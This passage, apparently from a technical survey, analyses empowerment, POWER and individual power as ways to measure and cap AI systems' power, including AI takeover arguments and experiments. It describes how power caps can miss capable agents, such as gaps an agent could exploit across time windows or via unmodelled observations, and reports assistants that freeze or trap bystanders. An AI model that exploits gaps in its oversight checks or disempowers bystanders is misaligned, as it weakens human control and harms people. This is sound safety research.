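Turner and colleagues constructed three small environments in which empowerment misrepresents an agent's control. In one, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. A hub with two side rooms behaves this way if the agent must return to the hub after each visit. After an odd number of steps the agent is in either side room, which gives 1 bit, and after an even number it is back at the hub, which gives 0. A proof that empowerment is 0 at 100 steps would therefore not establish its value at 99 steps.

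In the other two environments, the agent passes through a middle room and finishes in an end room. Suppose there are two of each. In the linked version, each middle room leads only to the end room on its own side, while in the free version each leads to both. Empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both versions, because the agent always has two possible locations. But the agent can choose its middle room and end room independently only in the free version. If a goal rewards the left middle room and the right end room, an agent in the linked version has to give up one reward.

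Turner and colleagues suggest one might repair the measure by using the whole trajectory, the list of all states visited, instead of the final state. They also mention restricting it to policies that always act the same way in the same state. The table compares these versions over 100 steps and adds an empty room with two spots, where the agent can stay or move at every step.

| Starting point | Final state only | Whole trajectory, any plan | Whole trajectory, same action in same state |
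|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with two side rooms | 0 bits | 50 bits | 1 bit |
| Linked rooms | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Free rooms | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Empty room with two spots | 1 bit | 100 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Server room | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Fork | 3.3 bits | 9.4 bits | 3 bits |

Measuring empowerment over trajectories distinguishes the linked rooms from the free ones. But if any plan is allowed, an agent that paces up and down an empty room gets 100 bits, while one that can choose among four permanent outcomes gets 2. POWER with uniform rewards ranks them in the opposite order, at 2/3 and 4/5 respectively. The fork's figure is also inflated, because waiting 30 steps before entering the Server room counts as a different result from waiting 31.

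The restriction to fixed rules removes most of this inflation, and the hub's value no longer alternates. The same restriction was harmless for POWER, but capacity counts every plan, including plans that the restriction excludes and an agent with memory can carry out, so the last column is not an upper bound for such an agent. The column for any plan does give an upper bound, but a limit on it would mostly restrict how long the agent may move about.

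### Agents that respond to what they see

The original definition assumes open-loop control, in which an agent chooses a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without responding to what it observes. Most agents of practical interest work in a closed loop, where each observation can affect the next action. Because mutual information is symmetric, in a closed loop it also counts the influence of observations on actions. If an agent copies what it sees, its actions and observations share a lot of information even though its actions affect nothing.

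Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, build on directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990 and Philippe Capdepuy later applied to empowerment:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Here $A_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ actions and $O_i$ for the observation that follows the $i$-th action. Each term measures how much information the first $i$ actions give about $O_i$ beyond what the earlier observations give. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest value of this sum over all agents that can react to their observations.

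The difference can be large. Suppose a door's code is picked at random from 1,000 possible codes each time, and a screen shows the current code just before the agent types.

| What the agent can do and what counts as the result | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Choose a code in advance; only the door counts | 0 bits |
| Choose a code in advance; the screen and the door both count | 0.011 bits |
| Read the screen, then type; the screen and the door both count | 1 bit |

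In the first row every code has the same chance of working, so the agent's choice of code does not affect how often the door opens. In the last row the agent decides whether the door opens. A safety test based on open-loop empowerment would therefore give 0 bits to an agent that can go through the door at will, and the agent would pass.

Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop calculations to take much more computation and make little difference in most scenarios. That may be right for mazes, where the agent learns nothing new on the way, but it's a poor assumption for a program that reads files and web pages before it acts. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the closed-loop version over whole trajectories and notes that it can't exceed $T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits, where $T$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal{A}|$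 the number of actions. Calculating this limit requires no dynamics model, but the limit is the same in every state with the same actions, so it can't distinguish a harmless position from a powerful one.

### A general definition and a trade-off

Abel and colleagues extend directed information to any period of actions and any period of observations. They also let the user choose the set of agents $\Lambda$ over which to take the maximum:

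$$\mathfrak{E}(\Lambda, e) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d}),$$

where $e$ is the environment, the actions run from step $a$ to step $b$, and the observations run from $c$ to $d$. One can restrict $\Lambda$ to agents with a certain amount of memory or computing power, and the result can only fall. This resembles the suboptimal version of POWER, and it requires the same knowledge of what an agent is unable to do.

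In the extreme case, $\Lambda$ contains a single agent, such as one particular neural network to be certified. The measure is then useless if the agent follows a deterministic rule. Its past observations completely determine its actions, so the actions add no information and every term in the sum is 0. The agent therefore has zero empowerment, even if it goes straight into the Server room.

The same framework defines plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. An agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and vice versa. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player is the other's environment, so Alice's influence on Bob's actions is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

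Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same periods cannot both be at their maximum, because their sum has a ceiling set by the length of the periods and the number of possible actions and observations. In extreme cases, one reaches the ceiling and the other is zero. They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a coin flip controls the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't affect it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from seeing it.

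A proof that an agent has high plasticity would do little to certify that its power is limited. The theorem covers one agent in one environment, and in that case a deterministic agent has no empowerment to limit. The plasticity measure also weights all influences on the agent equally, so an agent that responds to random flickers may score as high as one that responds to its supervisor.

### True and believed dynamics

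Empowerment depends on the probabilities $p(s \mid a)$, and an agent may be wrong about them. Salge and colleagues separate an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and the world, from the agent's own approximation, which depends on its model of the world. Suppose an agent at the fork wrongly believes that the Server room is locked and that trying the door would leave it where it is. It expects three possible results after one step, so it estimates its empowerment as $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, when its actual empowerment is 2 bits.

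Believed empowerment may be the better guide to what an agent will try. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use the capacity between actions and anticipated observations to distinguish low from high agency in a simulated T-shaped maze, and they vary the result by changing the agent's internal model. Believed empowerment is the wrong quantity for a safety limit, because an agent that hasn't yet discovered what its actions do could score 0.

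An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows about its current state. If a reliable two-way switch is equally likely to be wired normally or in reverse, someone who knows the wiring has 1 bit of control in either case, while someone who doesn't has 0 bits, because both choices lead to each result half the time. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls the second figure general empowerment and distinguishes it from context-dependent empowerment, which is calculated for each state and then averaged. Salge and colleagues report Capdepuy's proof that more knowledge of the state never lowers this average. To get an upper bound, a verifier should therefore assume a fully informed agent. It should also check each state separately, because an average can hide a few states with very high empowerment among many with none.

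### Sensors decide which results differ

Klyubin and colleagues count only the effects of an action that the agent itself perceives. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page counts, but a different result if the feeling in the hands counts as well. In another of their examples, a neurosurgeon can see that a patient is able to make a particular neuron fire, but this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the effect.

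One of their early experiments, which Salge and colleagues recount, shows the effect. An agent moves around a grid with a box in the centre that it can push. The agent can do the same things in both versions of the experiment, but its sensors differ. If it senses only its own position, empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If it also senses the box's position, empowerment is higher near the box.

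In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors for an agent on an infinite grid with a signal source at its centre. Each sensor compared the signal at up to 20 points and reported which point had the strongest signal. With the best sensors, four-step empowerment was 4.32 bits at the source, or $\log_2 20$, the maximum for 20 possible readings. It was 2.81 bits at a place 20 cells away along each axis, although the agent could move equally freely in both places. A sensor that reported the agent's exact position would have given $\log_2 41$, about 5.4 bits, everywhere.

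Counting only what the agent perceives makes sense for a drive meant to guide the agent, but it leaves a gap in a safety requirement. If the agent's sensors couldn't tell S1, S2, S3 and S4 apart, the Server room would have an empowerment of 0 bits, no matter how much the four outcomes differed for everyone else.

A cautious verifier could instead measure empowerment using the complete state of the environment. No sensor reading computed from the state can carry more information about the actions than the state does, so the resulting capacity is an upper bound for every possible sensor. But the complete state usually contains traces of everything the agent did. Suppose a program can press any of 100 keys and the computer logs each keystroke. After 50 keystrokes, the log alone gives the program an empowerment of $50\log_2 100$, or about 332 bits, whether it controls a power station or an empty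 text file. Salge and colleagues describe the same effect for an agent that can sense all its past actions, and call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-knowing, all-powerful agents find every state equally good.

### Resolution in continuous systems

When positions and movements can take any value, measuring empowerment also requires choosing how small a difference counts. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a sensor reports it exactly. A reading to one decimal place distinguishes ten results, or 3.3 bits, and every further decimal place adds another 3.3 bits. An exact reading has infinitely many decimal places, so the capacity is infinite, even if the number only controls the angle of a desk lamp.

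The finite precision of a computer simulation doesn't help much. Salge and colleagues point out that the results of almost any two action sequences differ in the last digits, so empowerment rises to the logarithm of the number of action sequences and becomes meaningless.

One remedy is to divide the range into intervals and ignore differences within each. But the boundaries between intervals then give different empowerment to positions that are otherwise alike. In an example from the same review, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and the sensor rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has none.

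The other remedy is to add random noise to the sensor, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does to keep capacity finite. If the agent's signal has an average power of at most $P$ and the noise is normally distributed with variance $N$, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right).$$

When the noise is a tenth the size of the signal, $P/N$ is 100 and the capacity is 3.3 bits. When it is a hundredth the size, the capacity is 6.6 bits. Under a 5-bit limit, the agent would pass in the first case and fail in the second. If the real noise is smaller than the assumed noise, the calculated capacity is too low to be a sound upper bound.

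### Whether empowerment needs goals

Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as independent of any task, which is correct in the narrow sense that its formula contains no reward function. Klyubin and colleagues see its greatest strength in the fact that nobody has to assign meaning to the sensor states. But choosing a sensor and its resolution groups outcomes together and ignores the differences within each group, just as a goal distribution can. The lamp-colour test therefore applies equally to both measures.

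Empowerment gives a designer less control than POWER over how much each difference between outcomes counts. A designer using POWER can make colour count for 1 per cent of a goal, but under empowerment every difference that the sensor reports reliably counts equally. A choice between two lamp colours therefore counts as 1 bit, the same as a choice between two permanent outcomes. A designer can reduce the weight of colour only by making the sensor read it less reliably, which requires the judgement about importance that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

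A designer who knows what matters can build that into the sensor. If O1 is a catastrophe, the sensor could detect only whether the agent is in O1. One-step empowerment is then 1 bit in the Office and 0 bits in the Server room, which is a sensible ranking. It is also 0 bits in O1, where the catastrophe has already happened and the agent can no longer affect it.

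## How empowerment and goal attainment bound each other

Empowerment counts the results an agent can choose between, whether or not they serve a goal. Individual power counts the goals an agent could attain, each weighted by its chance of success. A theorem about people who interact with AI systems connects the two measures and implies a limit on what a machine with low empowerment can achieve.

### Individual power

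Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, developed individual power to measure how much a person can do. Someone first writes a finite list of possible goals. For each goal $g$, let $C(s,g)$ be the probability that the person would attain it from state $s$ if they pursued it. One can discount late successes, but we leave discounting out here. Individual power is

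$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

If the person can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty and cannot attain any others, individual power is $\log_2 k$ bits. In the fork example, with the seven permanent outcomes as goals, individual power is 0 bits in Off, 1 bit in the Office, 2 bits in the Server room and about 2.8 bits at the fork. Adding the eight lamp colours raises empowerment in the Office to 4 bits, but individual power there stays at 1 bit if the goals ignore colour.

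Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. The logarithm comes from a requirement that power across two unrelated situations equal the sum of the power in each. If each combined goal pairs one goal from each situation, the probabilities of success multiply, and so do the sums over goals. The logarithm turns this product into a sum.

The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much reliability counts. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes can attain two goals, each with probability 1. A second person, who can choose between two coin tosses that each decide between a different pair of outcomes, can attain four goals, each with probability 1/2. At $\zeta = 1$, both have 1 bit of power. At $\zeta = 2$, which Heitzig and Potham consider a natural choice, the first still has 1 bit but the second has 0. Their axioms require $\zeta$ to be greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for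 more.

Individual power, unlike POWER, uses a model of how the person would actually behave, so it is lower if they would pursue a goal clumsily. If we assume the best policy for every goal and set $\zeta = 1$, then $2^{I(s)}$ divided by the number of goals is the average chance of success. In Off, the Office and the Server room, this average equals POWER when exactly one of the seven outcomes earns a reward.

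### The chain of bounds

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity. Suppose someone draws a person's goal $G$ at random from a list of $N$ goals. An observer who doesn't know the goal watches the trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation is the mutual information $I(G;\xi)$, the number of bits the observer learns about the goal on average. The theorem states that

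$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

$B(s)$ is a floor calculated from individual power. $I(A \to \xi)$ is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, given how they actually behave. $\mathfrak{E}(s)$ is closed-loop empowerment over the whole trajectory.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- All $N$ goals are equally likely, and the goal stays the same throughout.
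- The goals are disjoint, meaning that no trajectory satisfies two of them, and none is already certain at the start.
- There is a finite window of $T$ steps, within which each goal either succeeds or fails.
- The person, the AI system and the observer all see the full state, and the AI system acts without knowing the goal.

Only the lower bound depends on the goals being equally likely and disjoint. Real goals often overlap, but one can make them disjoint by counting only the first listed outcome that the person reaches.

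At the fork, with the seven permanent outcomes as goals and a window of 100 steps, the first three quantities are all about 2.8 bits. Empowerment is 9.4 bits because it also counts differences in timing.

### Why the bounds hold

In the proof of the first inequality, the observer guesses that the goal is the one the trajectory satisfied. This guess is right whenever the person succeeds, so the probability of a correct guess is at least the average chance of success. That average is at least $c = 2^{I(s)}/N$, since raising a probability to a power $\zeta \ge 1$ never increases it.

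Fano's inequality converts this success rate into information. After the guess, the observer may still be unsure whether it was right, which accounts for at most $h(c)$ bits, where $h(c)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $c$. If the guess was wrong, which happens with probability at most $1-c$, any of the other $N-1$ goals could be the true one. Subtracting both kinds of uncertainty from the original $\log_2 N$ bits gives

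$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1).$$

This applies when $c$ is at least $1/N$, the success rate of a blind guess. Below that, the floor is 0.

The second inequality uses Massey's result for channels with feedback. The goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions, so the trajectory shouldn't carry more information about the goal than the actions pass to it. Without feedback, this would follow from a standard rule about mutual information. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* explains that directed information must replace mutual information when there is feedback.

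The standard rule fails here because it requires the trajectory and the goal to be independent once the actions are known. Suppose the states are coin flips that nobody can affect, and the person's only action is to report whether the first flip matched their goal. The flips alone reveal nothing about the goal, but they reveal it when combined with the report, so the trajectory and the goal are still dependent once the report is known. Directed information avoids this problem, and it exceeds goal revelation only by the influence of random variation in the person's actions that the goal doesn't explain. The two are equal if each goal leads to one fixed rule of behaviour.

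The last inequality holds because empowerment is defined as the maximum directed information that any way of behaving can generate, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those ways.

The unreliable two-way switch from the discussion of channel capacity ends up in the chosen position 90 per cent of the time, so with its two positions as goals, $c$ is 0.9. The floor is then $1 - h(0.9)$, or 0.53 bits. This equals the switch's empowerment, and all four quantities in the chain are equal in this case.

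### Nine bits and no attainable goal

The converse doesn't hold, because high empowerment doesn't guarantee any success at reaching goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person stands in a hub with four rooms and a board of seven switches. Each of the person's goals is to enter a particular room. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches respond. The time window is three steps.

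| What responds | Possible trajectories | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Attainable goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | $8^3 = 512$ | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| The doors | 13 | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | All four |

With the switches active, the person has eight options at each step, since they can flip one of seven switches or none. With the doors active, they can enter one of four rooms at any of three steps or stay in the hub throughout. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore activate the switches and keep the doors shut. Adding switches or steps can make its preference for the switches arbitrarily large.

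*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees some reward. Effective empowerment is the information that people's current behaviour carries about later states. For a sufficiently patient person who chooses better actions more often, its square root is at most a constant times the person's average reward. But the proof assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over all states, which on the toggle board would mean that every setting of the switches matters to some goals. None of the board's goals concerns the switches, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

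### Swapped buttons

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. In another example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has one of two goals, and an interface delivers the outcome they want with probability 0.9. Otherwise it fails in a recognisable way that is the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal whenever the interface succeeds, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. The floor is only 0.53 bits because it depends on the success rate alone, not on whether the observer can recognise a failure.

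Now suppose someone swaps the two outcomes, but the person keeps pressing the same buttons. Each press leads to the wrong outcome or to a failure, so the probability of attaining either goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor also drops to 0. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal as well as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits.

This failure occurs only if the person does not adapt. Someone who noticed the swap would press the other button and again succeed 90 per cent of the time. To find an upper limit on a machine's abilities, a verifier should therefore calculate $C(s,g)$ for the best policy, as POWER does.

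### Random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how closely the measures agree in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose one of eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and every outcome was a goal. The person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

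The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The researchers then ranked the states in each environment by each measure. Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

| Measures compared | Average Kendall's τ | Environments with the same best state |
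|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8 per cent |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8 per cent |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | Not reported |

A $\tau$ of 0.751 means that two measures put about 88 per cent of pairs of states in the same order. The measures chose the same state 57.8 per cent of the time, whereas two random choices among 50 states would agree 2 per cent of the time, not half the time as in the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the result. The measures are closely related here, but one can't replace another when the choice of a single state matters. Agreement fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes. The set-up favours agreement because it has no irrelevant switches or swapped buttons.

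Heitzig and Potham prove a bound in the other direction for one-step environments like these. Empowerment is at most individual power if every outcome is a goal, $\zeta$ is 1 and the agent always takes the best action. For the unreliable switch, individual power is $\log_2 1.8$, or 0.85 bits, and empowerment is 0.53 bits.

### Limiting a machine's empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply the chain to people, for whom the floor is the useful end. For a machine, one can read it from the other end: if empowerment is at most $b$ bits, the floor must also be at most $b$. This limits the average chance of success $c$ over any list of $N$ disjoint goals. Whenever $c$ is above $1/N$, it must satisfy

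$$c\log_2(cN) + (1-c)\log_2\frac{(1-c)N}{N-1} \;\le\; b.$$

The chain holds for any behaviour, including the best policy for each goal, so the limit applies however capable the machine is. The limit also holds for every list of disjoint goals, so the verifier needs an upper bound on empowerment but no particular list.

| Disjoint goals | Average success with a free choice of two outcomes | Highest average success with 1 bit | Highest average success with 3 bits |
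|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 49% | 88% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 16% | 40% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0002% | 6.8% | 18% |

A machine with 1 bit of empowerment can have an average success rate of at most about 16 per cent over 1,024 goals. If it could only choose between two outcomes, its average would be 0.2 per cent. It can reach the limit in one step if it hits its chosen outcome about 16 per cent of the time and otherwise lands on one of the others at random. Its empowerment is then exactly 1 bit, so no tighter general limit is possible.

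*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) shows that channel capacity similarly understates how much an observation helps someone guess a secret. The paper proposes maximal leakage instead. If maximal leakage is $\ell$ bits, the observation multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most $2^\ell$. In a one-step environment where every outcome is a goal, maximal leakage from action to outcome has the same formula as individual power with $\zeta = 1$ and the best action for each goal. Limiting this quantity to 1 bit would keep average success over 1,024 outcomes at or below 0.2 per cent.

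A bound on the average still allows success at particular goals. Applying the inequality to shorter lists shows that a machine with 1 bit of empowerment could attain two disjoint goals with certainty, or up to 14 with a probability of at least one half each. For example, an agent in the Office satisfies a 1-bit limit even if O1 is a catastrophe.

Overlapping goals weaken the limit further. A second theorem by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues covers this case by comparing the success rate with the average share of goals that the agent's trajectories satisfy, whether or not the agent intended to satisfy them. If that share is 10 per cent, 1 bit of empowerment allows an average success rate of up to about 58 per cent. An agent that could only disable an off switch or leave it alone would have 1 bit of empowerment, and it could attain every goal on a list if disabling the switch were enough to satisfy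 them all.

The limit can also be far too strict. With 1,024 goals, it rules out nothing unless $b$ is below 10 bits. Yet even a 10-bit limit would allow the program with 100 logged keys only one keystroke, since two give it 13.3 bits. On the toggle board, a 5-bit limit would reject the version in which no goal is attainable and accept the one in which all four are. A sensor that recorded only the person's room would avoid this, but someone would first have to judge the switches irrelevant.

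The assumptions also leave gaps that an agent could exploit. It might spend one window on preparations that satisfy no goal and succeed in the next, so a verifier would have to check the starting state of every window. The theorem also depends on full observability. In the earlier example of a door with a random code, a model that leaves out the screen gives the agent 0 bits of empowerment. The theorem would then limit its average success at two goals, opening the door and keeping it shut, to 50 per cent, but an agent that can read the screen achieves either one every time.

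## Protecting the power people retain

A limit on a machine's power protects people only if the power they lose rises with the power it gains. Suppose a person stands at the fork while a machine in another building can either leave both doors open or lock them for good. The machine's one-step empowerment is 1 bit, which is below almost any cap. But if it locks the doors, the person can reach only one of the seven permanent outcomes, and their individual power falls from 2.8 bits to 0. By contrast, the program with the logged keys would soon exceed most caps, even if it only edits a text file that nobody reads.

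### When one party's gain is another's loss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power-over isn't always harmful. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent, for example, does not disempower the players. Illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination, disempowers someone by definition. Gaining power-to need not disempower anyone. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while patients also become able to do more.

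Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to, the ability to bring things about, which POWER, attainable utility and empowerment all measure. Bales rejects the argument that, since AI systems will gain power and one party's power is another's loss, people will lose power. The premise that AI systems will gain power concerns power-to, but one party's power is another's loss only when power means domination. The argument of Turner and colleagues has the same gap, since they only conjectured that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense.

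Longer arguments might fill the gap. An AI system could take resources that people need, or change the world in ways that make it less hospitable to them. It could also seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales thinks this last possibility requires capabilities within a certain range, because a weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one would gain little from them and face little threat from them. Even within that range, trade might serve the system's goals better than force. The most radical outcomes become plausible if those goals cover long periods and large scales, so that more resources always help. Bales considers the case for such assumptions speculative.

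A simulation in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* shows why the agent's objective matters. Two agents each apply torque only to their own pendulum, and an elastic tendon joins the pendulums' tips. When each agent maximises its own empowerment, a much stronger agent tends to swing its pendulum upright, keep it there and restrain the weaker agent's pendulum through the tendon. When their strengths are similar, both can get their pendulums upright.

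In another version, the right-hand agent maximises the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent can then get upright in many cases where it couldn't before, and a stronger helper makes this possible for weaker partners. A cap on the right-hand agent's torque would therefore prevent domination in the first version, but it would also prevent help in the second.

### A floor under human power

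The alternative is to require that people's power stay above some level. The earlier measures can be applied to a person if we treat the machine's policy as part of the person's environment. With open doors, uniform rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, a person at the fork has a POWER of 8/9. With both doors locked, only waiting and Off remain, and POWER falls to 2/3. To certify that POWER stays above the required level, a verifier needs a sound lower bound on it instead of an upper bound.

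Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment, and a floor on individual power would not detect them equally well.

| Kind | What people lose | Would a floor detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control | Partly: unused control shows up only if the calculation covers everything the machine could do |
| Incapacitation | The capacity to build a flourishing life | Yes, if the list of goals covers what such a life needs |
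| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over the course of civilisation | Hardly, because each individual had so little of it |

In one of Bales's examples of disenfranchisement, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Individual power barely changes, because everyone's daily options could stay the same and no individual could have steered a galactic civilisation anyway. Heitzig and Potham mention instead measuring a group's collective power by its ability to attain shared goals, but they do not develop the idea.

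A floor must also let people use their power. Someone who walks from the fork into the Office goes from 2.8 bits to 1, and has 0 bits after settling in O1, even if O1 is what they wanted. If the floor were 1 bit, a machine could comply only by keeping them out of O1. A designer could instead compare the person's power with what it would have been alongside a reference machine, but the result would then depend on the choice of reference, much as AUP's penalty depends on its baseline.

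### Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

Some researchers go further than setting a floor and train an assistant to maximise a person's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham (2025) note in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that Salge and Polani discussed this approach for a single person in 2017. It is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to infer what the person wants, so it can't act on a wrong guess about their goals.

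Exact empowerment is hard to compute. According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Du and colleagues (2020) approximated it by the variance of the final states reached by random behaviour. The approximation worked well in some settings but is hard to scale, and it doesn't necessarily help people reach their goals.

Variance also measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. If random behaviour leaves a person at position 0 or position 10 with equal probability, the variance is 25. If it leaves them at any of the positions 0 to 9 with equal probability, the variance is only 8.25, even though a free choice among ten positions carries 3.3 bits and a choice between two carries 1 bit.

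Myers, Ellis and colleagues instead train the assistant to maximise effective empowerment, summed over time with a discount. With $a_t$ for the person's action at step $t$ and $s^+$ for a later state, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, about ten on average when $\gamma = 0.9$. The assistant estimates the information from observed behaviour, using neural networks that learn which later states tend to follow which actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports that this method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

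Each information term depends on actual behaviour, so it can understate the capacity of the same channel but not overstate it. A floor based on these terms therefore errs on the safe side. But people with firm habits would score close to 0 and trigger false alarms.

### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that empowers one person may take power from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 5-by-5 grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal.

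They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. They counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander's discounted total empowerment over the episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Disempowering layouts when it maximises the user's empowerment | Disempowering layouts when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
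| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two more capable kinds of assistant. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it already assumed random bystander movement when estimating the user's empowerment.

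In the layouts with the largest losses, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage and stayed in it. A third left the bystander boxed into a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander brought no benefit.

Any drop in the bystander's empowerment counts as a loss, so these percentages show how often losses occurred but not how large they were. They also depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. Leaving the bystander in the corner counts as a loss only because a random assistant would sometimes move the box. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do that too, which lowers the baseline and may explain part of the 27 per cent figure.

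Another weakness of the empowerment estimate is that it covers three steps and simulates everyone, including the assistant, as moving at random after the person's first action. It therefore reflects where the assistant has left the bystander, but not that the assistant will keep blocking the way.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than the reference does, and these extra choices have a discounted total of $\eta$. If each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least $\delta$ bits and all other effects together restore at most $\epsilon$ bits, the bystander loses at least $\eta\delta - \epsilon$ bits. For example, if $\eta = 10$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the loss is at least 1.5 bits. This lower bound can prove that an assistant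 does harm, but a safety certificate would need an upper bound on the harm.

As a possible remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which agents had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward, while the bystander collected more.

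### Adding up power across people

A simple sum lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss. If a user goes from 2 bits to 5 while a bystander falls from 2 bits to 0, the total rises from 4 to 5. Heitzig and Potham designed an aggregate that gives more weight to people with little power. If $I_h(s)$ is the individual power of person $h$, present aggregate power is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

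Each term in the sum measures one person's disempowerment. It is 1 for someone with 0 bits, and at $\xi = 1$ it halves with every additional bit. In the example, $P$ falls from 1 to about −0.04, and no gain for the user could bring it back above 0.

The formula follows from axioms. Three of the most important are that everyone counts equally, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person to the population changes nothing.

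The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects a person's last bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that if $k \le 2^\xi - 1$, gains for $k$ other people who each have 1 bit can never make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. At $\xi = 1$, a gain for one other person cannot make up for that loss, but gains for two can: if both rise above 2 bits, $P$ goes up although someone has lost their last choice. The aggregate therefore sets a floor for each person only if $\xi$ is very large, about 33 to rule out such trades among eight billion people.

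Two further steps account for time and chance. In the version that is easiest to compute, long-term disempowerment $D$ satisfies

$$D(s) = 2^{-\eta P(s)} + \gamma_r\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[D(s')\right],$$

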